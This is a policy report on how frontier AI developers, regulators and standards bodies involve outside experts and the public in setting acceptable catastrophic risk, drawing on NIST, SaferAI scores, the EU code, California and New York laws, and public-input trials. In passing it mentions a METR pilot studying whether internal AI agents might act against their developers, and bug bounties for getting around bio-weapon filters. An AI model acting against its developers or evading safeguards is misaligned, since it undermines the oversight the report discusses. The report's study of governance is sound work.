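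Several researchers told NPR that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

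The restriction on conversations is probably the most serious of these, because employees can point out problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for. An assessor who can only read approved material may work carefully but investigate the wrong question.

Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by its CEO, Amodei (2026). Amodei describes the commitment as voluntary and wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. At both companies, these programs extend expert review further into the organization. They could make risk estimates much more reliable, but they don't give the evaluators or any other outsiders authority over how much risk the company accepts.

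### Reports from anyone

People without credentials have a more dependable way to give input when they have found a problem. OpenAI accepts reports of possible safety incidents through support tickets and online forms, and also learns of them from regulators and the press. Suppose a user fills in a form to report that a chatbot gave detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Staff would first assess whether this counts as an incident and how severe it is. A response team would look for the cause and contain the problem, and OpenAI would then work on a longer-term fix and check whether the law required it to notify the authorities.

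This is the closest OpenAI comes to NIST's idea of adjudicated feedback reaching the design team. But it depends on someone noticing a fault, and OpenAI doesn't promise in the framework to tell the user what happened next.

Anthropic pays people who find ways around its safeguards, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* puts the number of participants in this bug bounty in the hundreds. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal that its internal testing would find weaknesses in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all those participants combined. It built an automated system, compared the system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October.

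NIST's main reason for listening to outsiders is that they know things the team doesn't. That reason is getting weaker for this type of fault, but the point doesn't generalize very far, because a system that searches for loopholes can't show how much danger people are willing to accept.

Reader feedback has also led to small changes in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic released version 3.0, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026. Readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic changed both in version 3.1, which took effect 37 days after the release of version 3.0.

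One of the passages, which defined the threshold for automated AI research, referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean either that researchers became twice as productive or that AI capabilities improved twice as fast, and Anthropic chose the second meaning. That meaning is probably harder to satisfy, because progress also depends on computing power, and doubling researchers' productivity might speed it up by much less than a factor of two. The correction may therefore have raised the threshold as well as clarified it.

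The other change made explicit that Anthropic can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require a pause.

In its announcement, Anthropic called both updates minor and said that neither significantly changed the substance. In the version 3.4 changelog, it acknowledged that the new definition of the threshold involved "some substantive changes". Anthropic revised the definition again in July after further issues came up in discussion, but it did not specify who raised them.

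The readers' feedback counts as reporting a problem on the five-degree scale, though the problem was in a document rather than a model. Anthropic doesn't name the readers or list the suggestions it turned down, so it's hard to know how often a reader gets a result like this. Fixing an ambiguous sentence also costs a company much less than delaying a product.

Anyone who wants a larger change needs support inside the company. Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, executives and certain senior officers can propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department manages the process. OpenAI also reviews the framework at least once a year, taking account of new laws, model capabilities, incidents and industry standards, but it doesn't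 list public comments among the factors.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

In a survey of its members' frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum says that developers regularly discuss extreme risks with people in academia, government and industry. The list does not include civil society or the general public.

In the versions the forum surveyed, the Google, Meta and Microsoft frameworks judged a model's danger relative to what was already available. Microsoft considered how much capability a model added to existing tools. Meta focused on whether a model made possible a catastrophe that nobody could have caused before. Google could lower its security requirements for a model that was not meaningfully different from widely available ones, provided those hadn't contributed to severe risks. Google also warned that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar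 ones.

Anthropic's current policy likewise includes commitments that apply only under certain conditions among its competitors, so what rivals do can affect how much protection a developer provides. The forum says companies can update their thresholds as society's tolerance for risk changes, but it doesn't explain how they would learn of a change.

Google and Meta have given outside experts access in practice. Both took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. Microsoft and xAI did not take part.

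### The NIST clauses beside the companies' provisions

The table compares NIST's thirteen clauses on engagement with the closest provisions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. "Present" means a framework covers the main elements of the clause, and "partial" means it covers some of them. The ratings are judgments about wording, and another reader could reasonably rate several entries differently.

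| NIST clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 5.1: collect and use feedback from outside the team | Partial: comments from colleagues, and usually from trusted experts | Partial: may ask experts and other stakeholders |
| Govern 5.2: build adjudicated feedback into design | Partial: executives weigh comments, with no stated route to designers | Partial: incident reports can lead to lasting fixes |
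| Map 1.2: involve varied disciplines and backgrounds, and document it | Absent | Partial: academics, industry and governments, where appropriate |
| Map 5.1: use outside feedback as possible evidence on impacts | Present: outside evaluations and expert comments | Present: outside research and expert consultation |
| Map 5.2: regularly integrate feedback on good, bad and unexpected impacts | Partial: expert comments on periodic reports | Partial: staff handle reports of harm |
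| Measure 1.3: consult experts, users and affected communities in assessments | Partial: experts only | Partial: experts, possibly others |
| Measure 3.3: take problem reports and appeals from users and communities | Partial: bug bounty, no appeal | Partial: user reports, no appeal |
| Measure 4.1: consult experts and users on how to measure risks | Partial: experts can criticize the methods | Partial: experts inform the assessment |
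| Measure 4.2: use outside input to check that the system works as intended | Present: outside evaluations, as appropriate | Present: expert testing and outside evaluations |
| Measure 4.3: document changes in performance after consulting communities | Partial: reports changes in safeguards, without that consultation | Partial: updates model reports, without that consultation |
| Manage 4.1: capture user input after release, with appeal and override | Partial: bug bounty only | Partial: user reports only |
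| Manage 4.2: engage interested parties regularly as the system changes | Partial: usually experts | Partial: optional expert input |
| Manage 4.3: tell affected communities about incidents, and respond | Partial: may announce serious breaches of the policy | Partial: responds, notifies authorities and considers other outreach |

Most of the "partial" entries are partial because both companies hear from experts, and sometimes users, but not from the affected communities NIST also wants them to hear from.

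If Govern 5.1 is read narrowly, so that colleagues in other departments count as outsiders, Anthropic has a strong process. It seeks comprehensive internal feedback on every Risk Report and shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. This is a real safeguard, and staff may be better placed than anyone to spot a misleading report. But those employees work for the company whose decision they are examining, and at a publicly traded company many of them may also own shares.

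On the five-degree scale, the published Risk Reports and OpenAI's reports on its models fall under keeping people informed. The bug bounty, the incident forms and the correction to version 3.0 fall under problem reports. Nearly everything else is expert review, from Anthropic's informal comments to the embedded assessors. Neither company commits to public consultation. OpenAI's reference to "other stakeholders" would allow one but does not require it.

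### Who should settle the trade-off

The Frontier Model Forum goes well beyond these provisions by calling for public discussion of acceptable risk. It sees the question as partly a matter of "democratic decision-making" and leaves the "ultimate determination" to that discussion and to suitable governance structures. It gives developers the role of being open about their thresholds and how they reach decisions.

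Anthropic belongs to the forum, yet its CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide this question for its own models. A charitable explanation is that the forum lists the question under continuing work, and somebody has to decide whether to release a model before the public discussion has happened. Anthropic also suggests in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all frontier developers and determine whether their safety arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation.

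Review by a third party of that sort could still leave the public out. Auditors can judge whether a developer has kept its risk below a limit, but somebody must first choose the limit, and the forum's statement implies that the public should help. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits in its framework to organizing a public discussion of the limit, or to being bound by the outcome if somebody else organizes one.

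## Assessments that score or compare the frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI are typical in not consulting the public about how much risk to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examined the frameworks of twelve developers and found none that documented a process for setting a risk tolerance, let alone one that included the public. Two papers led by researchers at Oxford compare frontier AI practice with general risk standards, in which consultation is a regular activity. Neither paper disputes the finding, though both discuss experts much more than the public.

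### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues did this research at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management. They took their 65 criteria from an earlier proposal for adapting the methods of industries such as nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. Three of them had helped write that proposal. They scored every developer from 0% to 100% on each criterion, for a total of 780 scores, and explained each one. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the matter, 10% means a minimal reference, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

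Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so they think most developers could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices.

Public consultation is an exception, because the frameworks contain almost no examples of it to adopt. Criterion 2.1.2.1 gives developers credit for holding public consultations, or seeking guidance from regulators where it is available, when they set their risk tolerance. Its checklist has two items: a structured process for public input, and conditions under which the developer must get input from regulators. In the full results in the appendix, eleven developers scored 0% and Google DeepMind scored 10%. The table shows these scores alongside those for involving external auditors.

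| Developer | Overall | Setting a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators on it | Involving external auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% | 10% |
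| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% | 25% |

Even Google DeepMind's 10% score has little to do with the public. Stelling and colleagues gave the company credit for citing "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums" as influences on its capability thresholds. Reading research and talking to other developers involves neither public consultation nor guidance from a regulator. If the criterion had covered only the public, all twelve developers would probably have scored zero.

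This may be partly because most companies haven't stated a risk tolerance clearly enough for anyone to comment on it. No developer expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. For misuse of its models, xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. The two definitions differ by a factor of more than ten in casualties and more than 100 in dollars. They serve somewhat different purposes, but a difference that large suggests the companies made different value judgments. Neither framework described asking the public or a regulator about those judgments.

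### How little the criterion weighs

A developer's overall score says almost nothing about whether it consults the public. The weights in the appendix show why:

1. Criterion 2.1.2.1 makes up 50% of the item on how a developer sets its risk tolerance.
2. That item is 20% of the risk-tolerance score, so the criterion is 10% of that score.
3. Risk tolerance is 35% of the score for risk analysis and evaluation, which brings the criterion down to 3.5%.
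4. Risk analysis and evaluation is 25% of the overall score, so the criterion's final weight is 0.875%.

Google DeepMind's 10% on this criterion therefore added less than a tenth of a percentage point to its overall score. If Anthropic had committed to an exemplary public consultation and to getting regulators' views, its overall score would have risen from 34% to roughly 35%. The average weight of the 65 criteria is about 1.5%, so this one has a little over half the average weight. Having a board committee that oversees risk decisions has a weight of 2.5%.

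Outside experts have a much bigger place in the scoring. Ten criteria deal with work by third parties, such as validating the developer's account of how harm could come about, repeating its tests and auditing its compliance. Eight of the ten add up to about 11% of the overall score, roughly twelve times the weight given to the public and regulators together. (The other two count only when a developer does better on outside verification of its safeguards than on its own account of them.)

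Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by how much they judged it to matter for effective risk management. The resulting ranking is more useful for judging whether a company will keep to a limit than for judging who should set that limit, and a developer could rank first without consulting the public.

### What the zeros leave open

The criterion combines the public with regulators, so a middling score would be hard to interpret. A developer might earn one just by meeting privately with a government agency. The eleven zeros don't have this problem, since those developers got no credit for either group.

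A more serious limitation is that the researchers scored only what was in the frameworks. A company that consulted the public without committing to it in its framework would get no credit. A company could also get credit for a commitment it didn't keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of a model's abilities and test results) despite having committed to share evaluation results.

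They also scored whether a framework describes a process, without judging how good the process is. A company could therefore do well on this criterion by promising a consultation, even if it then ignored the answers. Higher scores in future won't show that developers have avoided participation washing.

The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and expected low scores in a field this young. A score of zero means that a company fell short of an ideal based on industries with decades of practice, not that it broke a rule or fell behind its competitors.

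SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, as the researchers disclose. G42 came third overall and scored highest for external auditors, so there is reason for some caution about the ranking. This hardly affects the finding on consultation, where G42 scored zero like nearly every other company. The ranking also depends on what an assessor counts. Meta scored 21% here, one point more than Google DeepMind, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

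Some of the scores are out of date. Anthropic's are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company rewrote in February 2026. All twelve developers scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but Anthropic now lets its external reviewers publish anything except confidential information, so it would probably score higher on that criterion. It would probably still score zero for consulting the public or regulators, since the current policy doesn't provide for consulting them when setting risk tolerance.

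OpenAI might now score slightly above zero, because its May 2026 framework says it "may solicit" input from "other stakeholders" and provides for feedback from government agencies. But the agencies' feedback is about which risks to cover, not how much risk to accept.

### Consultation in general risk standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk in any organization. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same approach to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these and several other standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta.

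Both ISO standards describe processes for "communication and consultation". Ziosi and colleagues explain that communication means getting information to particular audiences, while consultation means asking participants for feedback with the expectation that it will influence decisions. By this definition, publishing a report on a model's dangers is communication, and a survey is consultation only if the company intends to use the results.

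The frameworks do fairly well on communication. Most have a section on transparency, although companies decide how much to disclose. The frameworks also tend to mention consulting outsiders, but they vary in what triggers the consultation and how far it goes. The comparison's examples are expert feedback, third-party evaluations and stress tests. Ziosi and colleagues consider deeper outside testing crucial for frontier AI and say it rarely features in risk standards, so the developers are ahead of the standards on this point. They are also ahead on channels for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO standard explicitly covers.

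Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards include clear triggers for bringing in external experts. They mention stakeholders only as possible contributors to identifying risks, and they don't mention consulting the public. Vagueness about when experts get involved is a real weakness in the frameworks' consultation provisions, and OpenAI's "may solicit" is a good example. But a framework could fix it completely and still leave the choice of risk tolerance to executives and their advisers, so someone who read only this comparison might give the vagueness too much weight.

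The follow-up paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), deals with affected people more directly, but it sets communication and consultation aside. It describes this as one of the activities that cut across every stage of risk management, along with monitoring and record-keeping, and leaves them all out "to keep the scope manageable". Ziosi and colleagues may add them later. They also caution against assuming that an area with few listed problems is well developed or unimportant, so the omission doesn't imply that current consultation is adequate.

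In discussing planning, Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 23894 includes affected communities and society at large among the stakeholders an organization should identify. But they say that systematic methods for involving these stakeholders remain limited or underused. One open problem they list is how organizations can engage affected stakeholders during planning in a way that leads to concrete action on risk.

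They classify this as a shortcoming in implementation, their category for problems that persist even though experts agree and practice follows the standards. This suggests that they see the case for engagement as largely settled and think the difficulty is how to do it. That may be too optimistic for catastrophic risk. Their most detailed example is about autonomous vehicles, which might affect pedestrians, taxi unions and disability advocates in different ways. An engineered pandemic could threaten almost everyone, so there is no such obvious list of groups to invite.

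Ziosi and colleagues report proposals for public input on acceptable risk, for example through panels of different stakeholder groups. They raise this while discussing harms such as discrimination, which tests of a model's abilities may not reveal, so the passage only weakly supports consulting the public about pathogens. However, they include affected members of the public, along with developers, standards bodies and researchers, among those who should work out how to tie the criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms. They don't list the public for two later tasks, applying the criteria consistently and combining separate risks into an overall judgment. This comes close to letting a wider group help set the limit on acceptable risk while specialists check it.

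They also point out that the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in US aviation. This may be why SaferAI's researchers put regulators and the public in the same criterion. With guidance from either, the developer would no longer choose its tolerance entirely alone, although only a consultation would let people give their own views.

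### How far the assessments agree

The three works are consistent but not independent. Siméon Campos, who co-authored the SaferAI scores, also helped write the 2025 comparison, and two of his co-authors on the scores, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, contributed to the 2026 paper. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three unconnected groups. The overlap matters more for the choice of benchmark than for the basic finding, because anyone can read a framework and check whether it provides for public consultation.

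SaferAI gives consultation a low weight in its scores because of a judgment about what makes risk management effective, and the Oxford paper leaves it out because of the paper's scope. None of the researchers argues that consulting the public about catastrophic risk would be pointless.

The best defence of the developers in these works comes from Stelling and colleagues, who accept that flexible, incomplete commitments may be appropriate if a framework mainly helps a company learn how to manage new risks. A company wouldn't necessarily need to consult the public about that kind of working document. Stelling and colleagues are more concerned about such commitments if outsiders are meant to use the framework to hold the company to account, and legislators increasingly treat the frameworks that way.

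## What laws and official codes require

Developers of the most capable AI models now have legal duties in the European Union and California, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These rules give outside experts a firmer role, especially in Europe. But they don't require developers to consult the public or affected communities about catastrophic risk, and they let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

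### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities. Providers may follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or show in some other way that they comply with the act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations by demanding information, requiring access to models or recalling models.

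The European Commission describes the code's Safety and Security chapter as relevant to only a small number of providers. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15. The full text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

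The code's strictest requirements are on outside testing. Before releasing a model, a signatory must normally have external evaluators test it for these risks, in addition to its own staff. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company, with expertise in the risk and experience testing models. The company must give them adequate access and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

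A company can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it started looking for testers early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, the company must generally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless there is an exceptional reason. These requirements are considerably firmer than Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording on outside advice, which uses the phrases "usually" and "may solicit".

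The code's requirements for consulting the public are much looser. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather model-independent information about each risk, and lists eight methods as examples. The seventh is expert interviews or panels. The eighth is "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods", which might investigate how models affect people, including vulnerable groups.

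Community consultation is almost certainly optional. The code introduces it with "such as" rather than "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum set of required items. A company could use literature reviews and web searches without speaking to any member of the public.

The one limit on this freedom is that the research must have a breadth and depth appropriate to the risk. A regulator could therefore reasonably object if a company studied harmful manipulation without hearing from anybody who might be manipulated. That objection would be much harder to make about pathogens, because the public has less to teach a developer about them.

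Measure 3.5, on monitoring a model after release, is slightly stronger. Its examples include collecting feedback from users and holding "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders". Signatories must take these examples into account, but they could decide against holding such dialogues.

The code's introductory recitals also say it is important to engage "expert or lay representatives of civil society", but the purpose is to understand a model's effects. The code, like NIST, mostly treats outsiders as a source of knowledge.

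Under Measure 4.1, each company defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may proceed only if it determines that the model meets them. Its framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from external actors, including governments, influences that decision. A company with no such process can comply by stating that it has none, as with the similar promise at Seoul.

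Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give a regulator, the EU's AI Office, their unredacted frameworks and detailed reports on their models. The public gets summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### California's standards clause

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The act's main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

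Somebody who wanted developers to consult affected communities might hope that this clause makes NIST's provisions on engagement binding. It probably doesn't, because the argument needs three things to be true:

1. The AI RMF counts as a national standard. SB 53 doesn't name any standards, but NIST is the national standards agency and OpenAI lists the AI RMF among the standards that inform its approach. A company could reply that NIST itself calls the document a voluntary framework, though this seems a fairly weak reply.
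2. The developer has to incorporate the standard. The text only calls for a description of how the developer approaches doing so. A company could answer that it reviewed the AI RMF and adopted the parts it considered relevant to catastrophic risk.
3. Incorporating the AI RMF means adopting its clauses on engagement. But NIST lets organizations choose among the clauses, and Measure 1.3 leaves the need for consultation to the company's own risk tolerance.

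Some summaries make the clause sound stronger. The Governor of California (2025) announced that frameworks must describe how a company "has incorporated" standards, and Brookings, a think tank, says that they "must show alignment" with them. Courts would start with the statute's text. Even under the stronger readings, a company could align its framework with NIST's advice on testing and ignore its advice on communities.

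SB 53 has more force once a company has made a promise. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. A developer could face a penalty if its framework said it would consult nurses and public health groups every year and it then didn't. If the framework never promised this, failing to consult them would not break it. This makes voluntary commitments more credible, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer less binding words like "may".

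The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. The developer's report on each new model must summarize to what extent outside evaluators were involved. An earlier version of the bill, which a California State Assembly committee analyzed, would also have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted version has no such requirement.

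Each report on a new model must include a way for the public to contact the developer, although the developer has no duty to answer. California's Office of Emergency Services must also let anyone report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The office "shall" review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

The same act provides for a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster, with three seats for labor organizations and three for groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. It creates no comparable body for decisions about catastrophic risk.

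SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. This definition gives elected representatives some influence over which dangers a framework must address. But it doesn't limit how likely a catastrophe may be, and developers still choose their own capability thresholds.

### New York and the prospect of a federal law

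The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same standards clause as California's law. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating standards. A one-line answer would be riskier in New York than in California, but a detailed explanation of why the company doesn't consult communities would seem to satisfy the clause.

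The more promising difference is that the final version of New York's RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act allows this office to consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could perhaps require developers to publish which of NIST's clauses they follow and what they did with outside feedback. It's more doubtful that it could make them consult anyone, since its power is to implement the act, which doesn't impose that duty.

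Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which says the three states' laws address transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Much of this could still change. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Congress could also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would do so, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block models would move part of the decision about acceptable risk from companies to government, whether or not the government consulted anyone first.

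### Could ignoring NIST count as negligence?

A voluntary standard can also acquire legal weight through negligence suits, which are suits over a failure to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. Private individuals can't sue over violations of New York's RAISE Act, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. But both laws leave other legal remedies intact, so people harmed by a model could still sue for negligence.

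A court in such a case has to decide what reasonable care would have been. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that US courts often look at customs and standards, so the AI RMF could carry legal weight even though it is voluntary. A company that ignored advice from the national standards agency might have to explain why to the court.

Following industry custom isn't a complete defense to a negligence claim. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

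This matters for public consultation because frontier developers don't customarily do it. A plaintiff could argue that a consultation, like the radio, would have been cheap compared with the harm. Suppose it would have cost $2 million and had a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing a $50 billion disaster. The expected saving would be $5 million, so skipping the consultation looks careless. If the chance was one in a million, the expected saving would be only $50,000, and the decision to skip it looks sensible. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance with any confidence.

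The plaintiff would also have to show that the failure to consult caused the harm. A plaintiff could plausibly show this for a hiring program, where a disability organization could have pointed out the fault that kept someone from getting a job. In a case about an engineered pandemic, the plaintiff would probably have to argue that the public would have chosen a stricter limit, that the company would have accepted it, and that the limit would have kept the model from the attacker. A claim that the company ignored warnings from biologists or skipped standard tests would be much easier to make.

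So the negligence argument works reasonably well for NIST's advice on testing and documentation, but rather poorly for its advice on engagement. Kierans and colleagues seem to recognize that the current text is weak on engagement, because they want the next version of the AI RMF to "include requirements for incorporating diverse expertise and stakeholder perspectives".

Another, more general problem with liability is that a catastrophe could cause more damage than a company or its insurers could pay for. Liability would therefore have to work mainly by making companies more careful beforehand, for fear of a lawsuit. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators on how well they govern risk, not only on whether they meet the regulatory minimum. If insurers of AI developers did the same, they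 could ask about outside feedback long before anyone was hurt.

### What governments do with public comments

Legislators could close the gap more directly by requiring public consultation, or governments could run consultations themselves. The available evidence on government-run consultations about AI isn't encouraging.

In *Lost in Translation* (October 2025), Aaronson and Moreno compared government consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia. They examined how each government invited comments, what background material it offered, how widely it advertised, who responded, and whether officials showed that they had used the comments. They also placed each consultation on the IAP2 spectrum of participation.

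| Country | Subject | Comment period | Responses | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Responsible AI | June to August 2023 | 510 | Individuals (36% of the 447 published) |
| United States | Models with publicly available weights | February to March 2024 | 326 | Individuals (74%) |
| Colombia | National roadmap for ethical AI | Nine days in early 2024 | 73 | Academia (58%) |

The US consultation drew roughly one comment per million people. It is also the most relevant to catastrophic risk, because it covered the dangers of letting anybody download powerful models. The agency in charge asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Its final report mentioned the consultation but didn't show how the comments had affected the conclusions.

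Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed and left the draft's structure and content largely unchanged. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had carefully analyzed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the roadmap didn't identify any resulting changes.

Australia did better. It held a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of roundtables, then published a response that linked people's concerns to specific actions and cited individual submissions. A prominent result was a temporary expert group to help design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, although its decision to follow a public consultation with a group of experts gives their conclusion some support.

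The study relies mainly on what governments published, so it could miss comments that changed an official's mind without leaving a trace. But it covers countries that openly published the comments they received, and their governments are probably more transparent than average. The three cases suggest that a bare legal duty to consult could produce a few hundred comments, many from people already involved in the subject, and little visible effect, though they can't show that consultation on AI always fails. A duty to publish a reasoned reply would at least make participation washing easier to spot.

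### A British proposal to move the decision

The UK has no law specifically for frontier AI safety, and a parliamentary committee wants one that would stop companies from deciding which risks are acceptable. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) concludes that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The first of the ten gaps the committee identifies in the UK's arrangements is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

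This differs sharply from the EU code and the American state laws, under which a developer defines its own criteria or thresholds and then explains them. It also differs from public consultation, because the committee wants the country's research, innovation and academic institutions to inform the government's decisions, and the public would have influence mainly through Parliament. Whether elected government is the right channel for the public is disputed, but ministers who set a limit would at least have to defend it to voters.

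The proposal is still a recommendation. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* on 30 November that the prime minister had picked up many of the report's principles that day. That falls well short of a commitment to legislate for risk thresholds. The committee also acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could bar a model from the British market for exceeding a risk threshold, but that wouldn't protect people in Britain from a pathogen made with the same model abroad.

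## Trials in which AI companies asked the public

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked members of the public about AI since 2023, although their safety frameworks don't commit them to it. Most of the questions were about how chatbots and AI agents should behave. One exercise, which OpenAI agreed to respond to, was about what people thought mattered most for making AI safe. None of the trials covered how dangerous a model could be before its developer should hold it back.

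| Trial | Participants | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 (Anthropic) | About 1,000 US adults | Which rules should a chatbot follow? |
| Participatory AI Risk Prioritization, June 2023 (with OpenAI) | 1,000 Americans | What matters most in making AI safe for the public? |
| Community Forum, October 2023 (Meta) | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | What principles should guide how chatbots deal with users? |
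| Community Forum, October 2024 (Meta) | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How proactive, personalized and human-like should AI agents be? |
| Collective alignment, 2025 (OpenAI) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four chatbot answers is best? |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 (Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and three others) | 503 people in India and the US | How should people use AI agents? |

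### Rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a document that sets out how they should behave. In the original method, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answers to fit a list of principles. It then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and those judgments guide further training. A different list should therefore produce a somewhat different model.

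In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways for the public to influence technology, to get a list of chatbot rules from the public. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), they sought a sample that roughly matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography, and asked people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own.

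Participants voted on proposed rules using Polis, an open-source platform that shows each person one statement at a time to agree with, disagree with or pass over. The software groups people who tend to vote alike. It can then rank statements by multiplying the shares of support in each group, which favors statements that every group likes. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other has 300. A statement with 95% support in the first group and 20% in the second has the backing of 72.5% of voters but scores only 0.19. A statement with 70% support in both groups ranks higher, with a score of 0.49, despite having slightly fewer backers.

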